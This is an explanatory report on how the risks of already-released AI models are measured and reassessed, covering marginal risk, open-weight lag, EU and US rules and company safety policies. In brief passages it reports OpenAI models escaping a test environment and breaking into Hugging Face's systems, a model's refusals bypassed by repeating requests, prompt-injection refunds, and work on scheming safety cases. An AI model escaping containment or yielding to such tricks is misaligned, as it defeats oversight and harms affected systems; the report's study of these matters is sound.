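If the success rate without the model rises to 4%, absolute harm grows fivefold but marginal harm only doubles. If it rises to 5%, the model adds no harm, although 20 harmful events still occur. A developer deciding whether to withdraw the model needs the marginal figure, while a hospital setting its security budget needs the absolute one.

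The table assumes the same number of attempts with or without the model. But a free, easy-to-use model may tempt people who would not otherwise have tried. If only 300 of the 400 attempts would have happened without it, the model adds 400 × 0.05 − 300 × 0.05 = 5 events, even though it makes no attempt more likely to succeed.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning how much they increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. It reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams and disinformation, and found that most studies did not clearly assess marginal risk.

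Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. The assessor specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open-weight models, examines existing defences, presents evidence of the added risk, judges how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues expected the answer to change as models and society's defences develop. An estimate of marginal risk can go out of date faster than an estimate of absolute risk, because it also depends on which rival models are available. If a rival restricts access to a stronger model, the old model's marginal risk rises even though the old model hasn't changed. A developer that justifies an old model by its low marginal risk therefore has to keep checking what else people can get.

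The US government took up the idea in July 2024. NTIA (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, recommended monitoring open-weight models without mandating restrictions on them. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- it is greater for open-weight models than for closed ones
- it is greater than the risk from other technology, including less capable AI
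- it comes from future open-weight models, over and above those already in circulation.

If marginal risk is measured against the open models already available, an old open-weight model has none by definition, because it is part of the baseline. This makes sense for a government deciding whether to restrict new releases, but it is no reason to think the old model is harmless. NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it "wise to distribute an unsafe open model".

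### How closely downloadable models follow the frontier

NTIA recommended, among other things, measuring how long open-weight models take to match the leading closed ones, according to the Benton Institute's summary of its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Several organisations now do this. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

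AISI measured only hacking ability. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI found for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such tests, and they include no active defenders.

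CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking. The table gives these results and two other Epoch estimates. The later estimate appears in Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*.

| Source | Date | Ability | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 |
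| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | about 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | about 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The estimates differ on whether the gap is closing, but all put it at well under a year. They come from different tests, and the newsletter Interconnects points out that some of these comparisons use simple scaffolds instead of the ones models train with. AISI itself notes that the results do not show that open-weight models will soon match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

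If the lag stays this short, most API models will spend most of their time in service behind a model that anyone can download. GPT-4.1, which is due to retire in January 2027, scores 137.6 on Epoch's index. A version of DeepSeek-R1 released about six weeks after GPT-4.1 scores 142.2. The uncertainty ranges of those two scores overlap, but the range for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, is entirely above GPT-4.1's. So for at least its last year in service, GPT-4.1 will probably have offered misusers little that they could not get for free.

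These figures show which models misusers could get, but evidence of which ones they choose is harder to collect. Developers of open-weight models cannot monitor their users, so records of real misuse probably overrepresent API models, even if criminals prefer models they can download.

Ordinary users don't always choose the best model available, as the lasting demand for Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows. Misusers may also stay with a model they know how to use and whose safeguards somebody has already removed.

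### When the best model is not the best tool

Someone misusing a model also has to consider price and the risk of getting caught. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on its network tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Opus on the network attack, but about 70 runs with it cost as much as one with Opus. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's shorter tasks, but repeating the request a few times got round this. An attacker running a downloaded copy also has no account that a provider could ban.

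The best tool for a misuser may therefore be the best open-weight model, which is several months behind the frontier. This is a reason not to leave old models alone, but it applies to only a few of them, because newer open-weight models keep replacing the leader. Even people limited to home computers can soon switch to stronger models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier of a year earlier or less. An old open-weight model would keep its marginal risk for years only if companies stopped publishing stronger ones.

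A model also keeps its abilities after a stronger one is released. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Once GLM-5.3 is no longer the best open-weight model, its marginal risk will be small only because another freely available model can do the same.

Measuring marginal risk one company at a time can leave no company responsible for harm. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and attackers succeed 5% of the time with either model and 1% of the time without them. At 400 attempts a year, there are 20 harmful events. Each company can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would prevent none of them, because attackers would switch to the other. If both withdrew, there would be 4 events, so the two models together add 16 that aren't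 counted in either company's marginal risk.

Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed without AI, and that each of ten successive releases raises this rate by half a percentage point. At 400 attempts a year, each release adds 2 events, which might seem tolerable, but all ten raise the total from 4 events to 24. Each developer compares its model with a baseline that includes earlier releases, so each has to justify only 2 of the 20 added events.

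Marginal risk is a poor guide to harms in which the model itself malfunctions or is attacked. If a shop's customer service software runs an old model that hidden instructions can trick into issuing refunds, attackers can exploit it even if stronger models exist elsewhere. Similarly, an old model that deletes a user's mail by mistake does so whether or not a better one exists. For these harms, the relevant comparison is with the model the deployer could switch to, which might be safer or might have faults of its own.

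### Exemptions in the EU's code

The EU's code already reflects part of the argument that a model matters less once stronger ones are available. Developers who sign it promise to protect their models' weights from theft and unauthorised access until they publish the weights or securely delete them. This doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The exemption is sound for theft aimed at misuse, because a thief would get a weaker model than one they could download for free.

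With a lag of 4 to 7 months and a service life of 12 to 21 months, a typical API model could qualify for this exemption for roughly half its life or more. It could also qualify after retirement, while a company such as Anthropic keeps the weights in storage. The exemption covers only security, so the developer still has to assess how people might misuse the model.

The code does not explain how to compare two models when each is better at something. The choice of test matters, as CAISI's two results for GLM-5.2 show. An old model could be worse than an open-weight model at almost everything and still be better at designing a biological weapon. Its developer would still have a good reason to guard the old model's weights.

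The code lets developers skip some requirements, such as outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor differences that do not materially raise the risk, and must create no materially different danger. The developer must have no good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. It must also know that model in detail, so it usually cannot use a rival's API model as the reference.

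An old model can still matter after stronger ones overtake it, because other models' exemptions depend on its assessment. A model that was already on the market when the code came out can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's full assessment. If a reference model loses that status, the developer relying on it has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

The experts who chaired the drafting want the rules to stay focused on the most advanced models as AI improves. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that affects society, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The chairs warned that hundreds of models might pass this threshold within a few years. They asked the European Commission to state that the duties for these models apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

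By Epoch's estimates, the threshold tracks ability poorly. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and its June 2023 version scores 121.8 on the index. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, but scores 148.2. Under the chairs' reading, an old model would eventually fall outside these duties because other models had improved, even if people still used it.

### Marginal risk in Anthropic's policy

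Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep those risks acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the second version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival developed an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. They think relying on this clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.

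Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the language about pausing. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead. It now publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its publicly available models and assess both overall and marginal risk. An old model that is still in service therefore counts towards the overall assessment, even if its marginal risk is close to zero. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

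The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that no finding in a Risk Report automatically blocks a release, and that Anthropic judges the strength of its own arguments. He would require the board and the trust to approve any substantial increase in capabilities, whether or not the company relied on marginal risk. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, thinks staff have less reason to play down what they find when a report cannot block a release.

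Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments and use Anthropic as an excuse, but they think openness about the policy's limits is better than a promise Anthropic would not keep.

Reporting both kinds of risk is an improvement, because a company that reported only marginal risk could leave out the 20 events in the last column of the illustration. But marginal risk depends on what people could do without Anthropic's models, so Anthropic itself has to estimate the abilities and safeguards of rivals' systems. Its policy requires an outside review only when a model meets a very high capability threshold and the company has significantly redacted the report.

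## What do laws, codes and company policies require after release?

Anthropic wrote its own promise to publish Risk Reports and can change it. Developers that offer the most advanced models in the European Union also have legal duties, which continue after release. Most of these duties require a developer to act when something undermines its earlier judgement that a model's risk is acceptable, and the developer usually decides whether that has happened. None of the laws and policies described below requires a developer to repeat its full tests at fixed intervals on every model it still offers.

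### Who the EU rules bind, and from when

The EU AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most advanced models. The code of practice sets out one way to do so, but companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

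The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them, including by demanding information, getting access to a model and ordering a recall. By the end of November 2026 it had held these powers for less than four months, so the text of the code is still the best guide to what developers have to do.

Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance with the new rules. Few API models of that age will stay in service until the deadline. Among the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models compared earlier, the last one released before August 2025 to leave service is GPT-4.1, in January 2027. Providers that retire old models on the ordinary schedule therefore avoid having to assess them under the new rules. But people will still be running copies of open-weight models from 2024 and early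 2025 when the deadline arrives.

### Monitoring after release

Developers that sign the code promise to monitor a model for as long as they offer it. Measure 3.5 requires them to gather information about the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (what it is in a position to do, such as browse the web or run code) and effects. They use this information to judge whether the risk is still acceptable and whether to update the Model Report. In that report, they justify their decision to release the model to the AI Office, which supervises such models for the Commission.

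The European Commission's text gives eleven examples of monitoring methods, including collecting users' feedback, paying people who find faults, and watching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model. Developers must take the examples into account but can choose among them. A developer that sells a product containing its own model must monitor the model inside that product. The code has no equivalent requirement for products that other companies build.

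Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model. This includes the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. Evaluators can publish their findings, and the developer normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. Outsiders could therefore apply a new testing method to an unchanged model even if its developer saw no reason to.

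But this right will probably cover few old models, because the code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models also applies here. Once a newer model has passed a full assessment, its developer's older models can usually qualify for the exemption by comparison with it, unless they have weaker safeguards that materially raise the risk.

Monitoring lasts until the developer withdraws the model from the market. That end point is fairly clear for API models, although Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired but still offers to paying users, seems to need monitoring for longer. The end point is much less clear for open-weight models. A developer that removes the weights from its own page has arguably stopped offering the model, but other people's copies remain available.

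### Stating when the justification would fail

Before release, a developer has to explain in the Model Report why it considers the model's risks acceptable. Measure 7.2 also requires it to list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, the developer has a reason to reopen the assessment.

Take the earlier example of a developer that measures a time horizon of 2 hours on hacking tasks and would consider 8 hours dangerous. It could write that its justification fails if anyone measures more than 4 hours, whatever scaffold or token budget they use. If an outside group then measured 5 hours by allowing more tokens, the developer could not easily dismiss the result, because it had set the limit in advance.

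The developer writes the conditions, though, and vague ones are easier for it to comply with. It would be hard to hold a developer to a condition such as "a significant change in the threat landscape". The public may also never see the conditions, because developers send the full report to the AI Office and have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

The code also requires a safety margin that allows for later changes. The margin should cover uncertainty from improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that people bypass or disable. A developer with a wide margin can accommodate more of these changes before it has to reopen the assessment.

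### Events that reopen the assessment

The main duty to reassess is in Measure 7.6, which requires a developer to update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. The measure gives five examples, none of which requires the weights to change. The table applies the measure to a frozen model.

| What happens | Ground in the code | Does the developer have to update? |
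|---|---|---|
| One of the developer's own stated conditions comes about | Listed condition | Yes |
| The developer connects the model to a web browser | Changed affordances | Yes, before launch, if the change is material |
| The developer lets the model use far more computing per answer | Changed capabilities or affordances | Yes, before launch, if the change is material |
| Another company builds the model into a new kind of product | Changed use or integration | Yes, if the change is material |
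| A similar model is involved in a serious incident | Incident or near miss | Yes, if it undermines the justification |
| Researchers find a much better way to test models | Improved evaluation methods | Yes, if it undermines the justification |
| The developer cuts the price by 80% | None that mentions price | Only if people's use changes materially |
| Two years pass | None | No |

The ground concerning test methods does the most to keep old assessments accurate, because it can apply even when the model and its use have not changed. AISI's finding about larger token budgets is a plausible example, since it gives a developer that tested with a small budget reason to think its result was too low. The developer could still conclude that the justification stood if the model was far below the dangerous level.

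The code's list does not mention weakened safeguards, although elsewhere the code gives them as a reason to review the developer's overall safety framework. More browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded once Anthropic used stronger ones. That increase would have to come under the general duty or the list's broad last ground, which covers any other sign that an assessment is materially inaccurate.

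An update involves the full process of identifying, analysing and judging the risks, but developers need not repeat parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. They must give the update to the AI Office within five business days of finishing it.

A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before the changed version goes on the market. In all other cases, the code requires an update within "a reasonable amount of time", which it does not define, after the developer learns of grounds for one. In the meantime, the model can stay on the market unless the developer decides that its risks are unacceptable or soon will be.

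Incident reports have firmer deadlines, which apply to old models as well as new ones. A developer must make an initial report within 2 days if its model's involvement led to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within 5 days if it led to a serious cybersecurity breach, and within 10 days if it led to a death. Any reassessment that follows has only the looser deadline.

Developers also have to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. Few API models stay available for a quarter of that time. The records would help anyone repeating an old test on a retired or open-weight model, but they would not preserve other software the test relied on, such as the discontinued model that Anthropic used to judge its browser attacks.

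### Does another company's tool count as a change?

OpenClaw gave Claude and ChatGPT access to people's email and files without any action by Anthropic or OpenAI. Whether a developer must reassess a model's risks because of such a tool depends on what counts as the model and its use under the code.

Several parts of the text suggest that it can. The glossary treats versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model, so "model" means more than a set of weights. The code defines use as use by the developer "or other actors". The relevant grounds in Measure 7.6 include "access to additional tools" and changed integrations, and they don't require the developer to have supplied the tool or approved the integration.

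Other parts of the code limit the duty to update. The firm deadline applies only to deliberate changes to a model that reach the market, which most naturally means changes by the developer itself. For changes made by others, the duty in practice begins when the developer learns of them, and the code does not require it to monitor other companies' products directly. A developer that pays little attention will therefore have fewer duties, though it cannot ignore outside changes entirely because its monitoring must still be appropriate.

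The most reasonable reading is that a third party's tool counts if the developer knows of it and it materially changes what people do with the model. A free program that spreads within weeks and gives a model control of people's computers would probably count, but a browser plug-in with a few hundred users probably would not.

Before release, developers have to test a model with scaffolds and tools equivalent to those people already use with similar models, provided they know of them and cannot rule out similar use of their own model. A model released after OpenClaw spread should therefore have been tested with comparable access. For a model already on the market, OpenClaw matters only if it gives the developer grounds for an update.

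### The six-month update

The code also sets one date. If a model is among a provider's most capable on the market, the provider must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. There are three exemptions:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report
- the provider will release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk the developer has identified.

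The first exemption seems intended for a frozen model, but its scope is uncertain. Measure 7.6 lists more computing power at use as one way a model's capabilities or affordances can change, so fixed weights are not enough to qualify. The exemption also omits the word "materially", which appears in the general duty, so on a strict reading one new tool would restore the six-month update requirement. A provider could reply that only its own changes count. The code's list of affordances does not settle whether that is right, because it mixes them with other sources of risk, such as the number of users and the motives of attackers.

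Even without the exemption, the duty would lapse for most models while people were still using them. If a provider released a stronger flagship every five months and regarded only the newest as its most capable, no model would reach its first six-month update. The code refers to a provider's "most capable models" in the plural, so the AI Office could insist that the group include more than one. But a typical API model stays in service for more than a year, and its provider usually releases stronger ones well before retiring it.

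Measure 1.2 requires developers to run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their safety framework. A trigger point may be a date, an increase in computing or a change in who has access. A developer could promise to run a short set of hacking tests each January on every model it sells. It could also choose triggers that an unchanged model would never reach, such as stages of training, though it would have to justify the choice.

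Developers must also review the framework itself at least once every 12 months, counting from the release of a model. They check whether its procedures suit their models and whether they have followed them. This review could reveal that nobody had looked at an old model for some time, but it does not involve testing each model again.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so GPT-4 exceeds the EU's but not California's.

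These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a modification is substantial. By default, companies send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

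None of this requires a developer to reassess a model it has not changed. The annual review covers the framework, and the quarterly summaries cover use inside the company. A better scaffold built by someone else does not count as the developer releasing a modified version. The developer would have to report an incident involving an old model, but the law does not require it to retest the model afterwards.

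New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach in concentrating on published frameworks, new releases and incidents. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws could still prompt reassessment indirectly, because a company that promises in its published framework to retest old models could face a penalty for breaking that promise. That risk also gives companies a reason not to promise more than the law requires.

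### How Anthropic's schedule changed

Anthropic has changed its rules on repeat testing several times and explained some of the reasons. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required evaluations every three months to keep up with improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It also required them after each fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power.

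Within about a year, Anthropic missed its three-month testing deadline by three days. Anthropic (2026) says in the policy history on its website that the delay let its teams improve their elicitation. In the same entry, from October 2024, it admits that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. Anthropic concluded that the three-month schedule encouraged rushed tests, and extended the interval to six months. The missing techniques matter more than the three-day delay, because a weak test repeated every three months can keep producing the same wrong result.

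The new rule in the March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires a comprehensive assessment when "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated". These methods include better prompts and scaffolds. The rule describes its trigger in terms of progress, but Anthropic had no way to measure how much these methods had improved a model, so it counted the six months in calendar time.

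This was the closest Anthropic came to a rule for retesting unchanged models. The preliminary check applied to "new and existing models, as needed", and a model that met the six-month condition needed full testing even if its weights had not changed. Anthropic aimed to finish that testing within about a month, so ideally a model would go no more than about seven months between full assessments.

However, the check was meant to find out whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to have a comprehensive assessment. If Anthropic had just tested a stronger model, it could argue that an older, weaker one did not need testing. The policy does not specify whether assessing the newer model restarted the six months for the older one.

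The 2025 policy also required testers to forecast informally how much a model's scores would rise with better elicitation before the next round of tests. It required Anthropic to re-approve its stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, at least once a year.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the six-month trigger in February 2026. The version that took effect in July (Anthropic, 2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models that Anthropic offers to the public on a stated date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic must document each model's evaluations, results and safeguards, but it can analyse similar models together. It does not have to retest a model that already has results.

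Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or when it starts using such a model internally and the model could pose significantly greater risks. A new scaffold, or a new way around an existing model's safeguards, does not require such an analysis. Anthropic would normally address these developments in the next Risk Report, up to six months later, though it could act sooner.

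Since the change, old models appear in a public document at least twice a year, and Anthropic must report noteworthy changes to the safeguards it has described. Anthropic also has an outside reviewer check about once a year whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, which should reveal a late report. But progress in elicitation is no longer a reason under the policy to retest an existing model.

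### What the Risk Reports say about older models

Anthropic has kept to the new schedule so far. It published the first Risk Report in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, just inside the six-month limit. It also published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. The next full report is due by mid-February 2027.

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026) covers all of the company's models but bases most of its analysis on Claude Opus 4.6, then the most capable. For chemical and biological weapons that already exist, it also examines the nine-month-old Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic chose because it was the most capable model with only the lighter protections, known as ASL-2.

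Assessing the strongest model under a given set of protections is an efficient way to cover many old models, because if it poses little risk, weaker models under the same protections should pose no more. This argument is sound for dangers that increase with general ability. It is less reliable if an older model has a weakness of its own, for example if a known trick defeats its safeguards but not those of the stronger model.

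An outside review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, concluded that another part of the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion about the risk of AI systems automating research. Among other things, METR criticized the size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. These criticisms concern the newest model, but if the analysis of the strongest model is weak, it cannot support conclusions about older models that depend on the same reasoning.

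The second report shows how a repeat assessment can correct an earlier one. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in this protection that lasted until April 2026, so the filters were off for the contractor chats when the February report appeared. After learning of the gap, Anthropic downgraded one of its February verdicts.

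This problem was in how Anthropic had set up the safeguards, so retesting the models' abilities would not have found it. Finding it required checking whether the documented protections were running. A rule that reopened an assessment only when a model changed would also have missed it.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", and was less sure of its judgement than before. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said this was because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. This explanation concerned Model 2, an unreleased system that Anthropic uses internally. Old models are easier to measure, since many still fail some tasks that the newest models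 always complete.

The August report ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), but it described the situation on 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after that date, so the report did not cover it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now felt long. A month's delay makes little difference for a model that has been on sale for a year, unless something has just happened to it.

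The August report also shows that newer protections may not reach older models. Anthropic had begun rewriting some of the text that a model produces between its uses of tools, so that outsiders could not easily train their own models on it. In July this defence applied only to Claude Fable 5, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Somebody wanting such training material could have used an older Claude model, though that model would have been less capable.

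### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind made a similar move away from fixed intervals. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The September 2025 version says the company will evaluate its most powerful models regularly but gives no interval. It also provides for changes to a model's safety case if monitoring after release shows they are necessary.

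Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, events trigger risk assessments. The framework covers new frontier models, and existing ones if a significant change in deployment conditions means that earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Its examples are allowing customers to fine-tune a model, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. OpenAI decides all three, so the rule is harder to apply to a change made by someone else, even if it has the same effect on the risk.

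Meta's rule is broader. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* promises to promptly update a model's published risk report (its "preparedness report") when a change in circumstances, such as a major incident or a release with more affordances, materially alters the earlier assessment. Meta also promises a new report if it releases an existing model with new tools or scaffolding that materially increase its dangerous capabilities. A scaffold built by someone else could also count as a change in circumstances, but Meta decides whether the change is material.

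| Company | Scheduled review of released models | Events that reopen an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report on all public models every 3 to 6 months | Separate analysis only for new, significantly more capable models |
| Google DeepMind | Most powerful models "regularly" | Findings from monitoring after release |
| OpenAI | No interval | Major changes in how OpenAI deploys the model |
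| Meta | No interval for updating reports | Any change that materially alters the assessment |

Of the four companies, only Anthropic has a deadline that covers its older models, and Meta has the broadest list of events that require a response. A company that combined the two approaches would have to report on every model twice a year and respond to important changes in between.

Meta's example of a model moving from closed to open release is important because a new assessment can't keep the weights private once they are public.

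## Should an assessment expire on a fixed date or be reopened when something changes?

A developer can reassess its models on set dates, such as every six months, or only when something changes, such as when someone discovers a new attack. Scheduled reassessments waste effort when little has changed, and waiting for a change works only if somebody notices it. Doing both is probably best for capable models, because developers learn of many relevant changes late or not at all. The right interval between scheduled reassessments depends on what each one costs, how often assessments become wrong, and how much harm a wrong assessment could do before anyone notices.

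### Expiry unless renewed

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a developer show that its system is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe (for example, a probability below 0.1%) during a stated "deployment window". The developer would need a reassessment to extend the window, much as companies in other industries have to renew their certificates.

A probability of harm means little without a period of time. A system with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 1% chance over ten years. The developer of an open-weight model cannot state such a probability for the model's whole life, because nobody knows when people will stop using it.

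The EU AI Act already uses expiry dates for other kinds of AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 44*, certificates for high-risk systems last at most five years for products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and at most four years for a list of sensitive uses. A provider can extend a certificate only after a re-assessment. These periods would be too long for frontier models. Even gpt-4-0613, which lasted 40 months, would have gone out of service before a four-year certificate expired.

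A reassessment on a fixed date can reveal unreported changes and mistakes in the original assessment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers examined an argument that Google DeepMind published in 2025. The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, partly because doing so would require the stealth of the most skilled humans.

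The reviewers pointed to two disasters that happened without stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both cases were public before Google DeepMind made its argument, so reopening the assessment only after new events might never have exposed the problem with that argument.

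If an assessment is reviewed every six months, a change in the first week after a review can go unexamined for most of that time. Scheduled reviews also take as much work when nothing has changed. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, studied how outside evaluators could work inside AI companies with employee-level access. They warn that a predictable schedule gives a company time to select its documents and prepare its staff. Unannounced checks would avoid this, but they are harder to organise.

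### Reopening only on triggers

OpenAI's rules come close to this position, since they set no interval and reopen an assessment only after a significant change in deployment. Among researchers, the nearest support comes from the 22 experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They did not agree on how often to update a risk estimate, but they generally agreed that substantive changes in the evidence should prompt updates, rather than "fixed calendar schedules alone". Their examples include the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack campaign and a new evaluation result. The word "alone" leaves room for scheduled updates too, but they objected that a schedule by itself reacts too slowly when conditions change fast and wastes effort when they don't.

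A trigger also shows evaluators where to look. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved in that incident, far less time than a full review of the company would have taken. But the investigation could begin only after the attack, and Charnock and colleagues note that some triggers are activated only after harm has happened.

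Charnock and colleagues list other weaknesses. A company may find it hard to tell whether an event counts as a trigger for reassessment, the company and its evaluators may disagree about it, and outsiders often can't see the event unless the company reports it. Small changes can also add up. If ten new tools each raise a model's success rate by 5%, the total rise is about 63%, but a developer could reasonably regard each tool as immaterial.

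Reopening an assessment only when something changes requires few reassessments, but the developer has to pay someone to watch for changes. A developer that does this without monitoring for them has in effect decided not to reassess.

### Dates with triggers in between

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, sets out a detailed version of this combination. Each piece of evidence about a system gets a record, with a review date and a list of the components it depends on, such as the model, its tools, its permissions and its safeguards. Somebody looks at the evidence again when the date arrives or when a component changes, whichever comes first. The work that follows depends on the size of the change and on how much the evidence relies on the component:

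| Evidence relies on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To some extent | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Only slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence that needs a retest can support existing uses until a stated deadline, but the company can't rely on it to give the system more authority. If evidence is invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved. The same change can affect some evidence more than others. For example, connecting a frozen model to a payment system is a major change for the evidence about fraud but may not affect the evidence about biological weapons.

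Srivastava's components are all parts of the deployed system, so they don't include attack methods invented elsewhere. Unless the company lists such events separately, only the review date will make it look for them. He suggests that an authorisation should last at most 90 days for the most urgent risks and a year for the least urgent. These periods are illustrative, and nobody has tested whether the scheme improves decisions. The scheme also doesn't handle a series of small changes, for which he advises companies to set their own limit.

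A single expiry date for the whole assessment may be wasteful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes checking each claim as often as its subject changes. Claims about users' behaviour would need continuous automatic monitoring, and any assurance would lapse when its assumptions failed or its set period ended. For a frozen model, the developer would test the safeguards often, because attackers keep finding ways round them, but would hardly ever need to repeat a test of the bare weights with the original prompts and settings.

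The drawback is that a company pays for monitoring and for scheduled reviews, and some of the scheduled reviews will find nothing.

### One thorough assessment with a large margin

A developer could instead test a model so hard, and leave such a wide margin below the dangerous level, that later changes would not matter. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that use does not change a frozen model. The margin therefore has to allow for changes outside the model.

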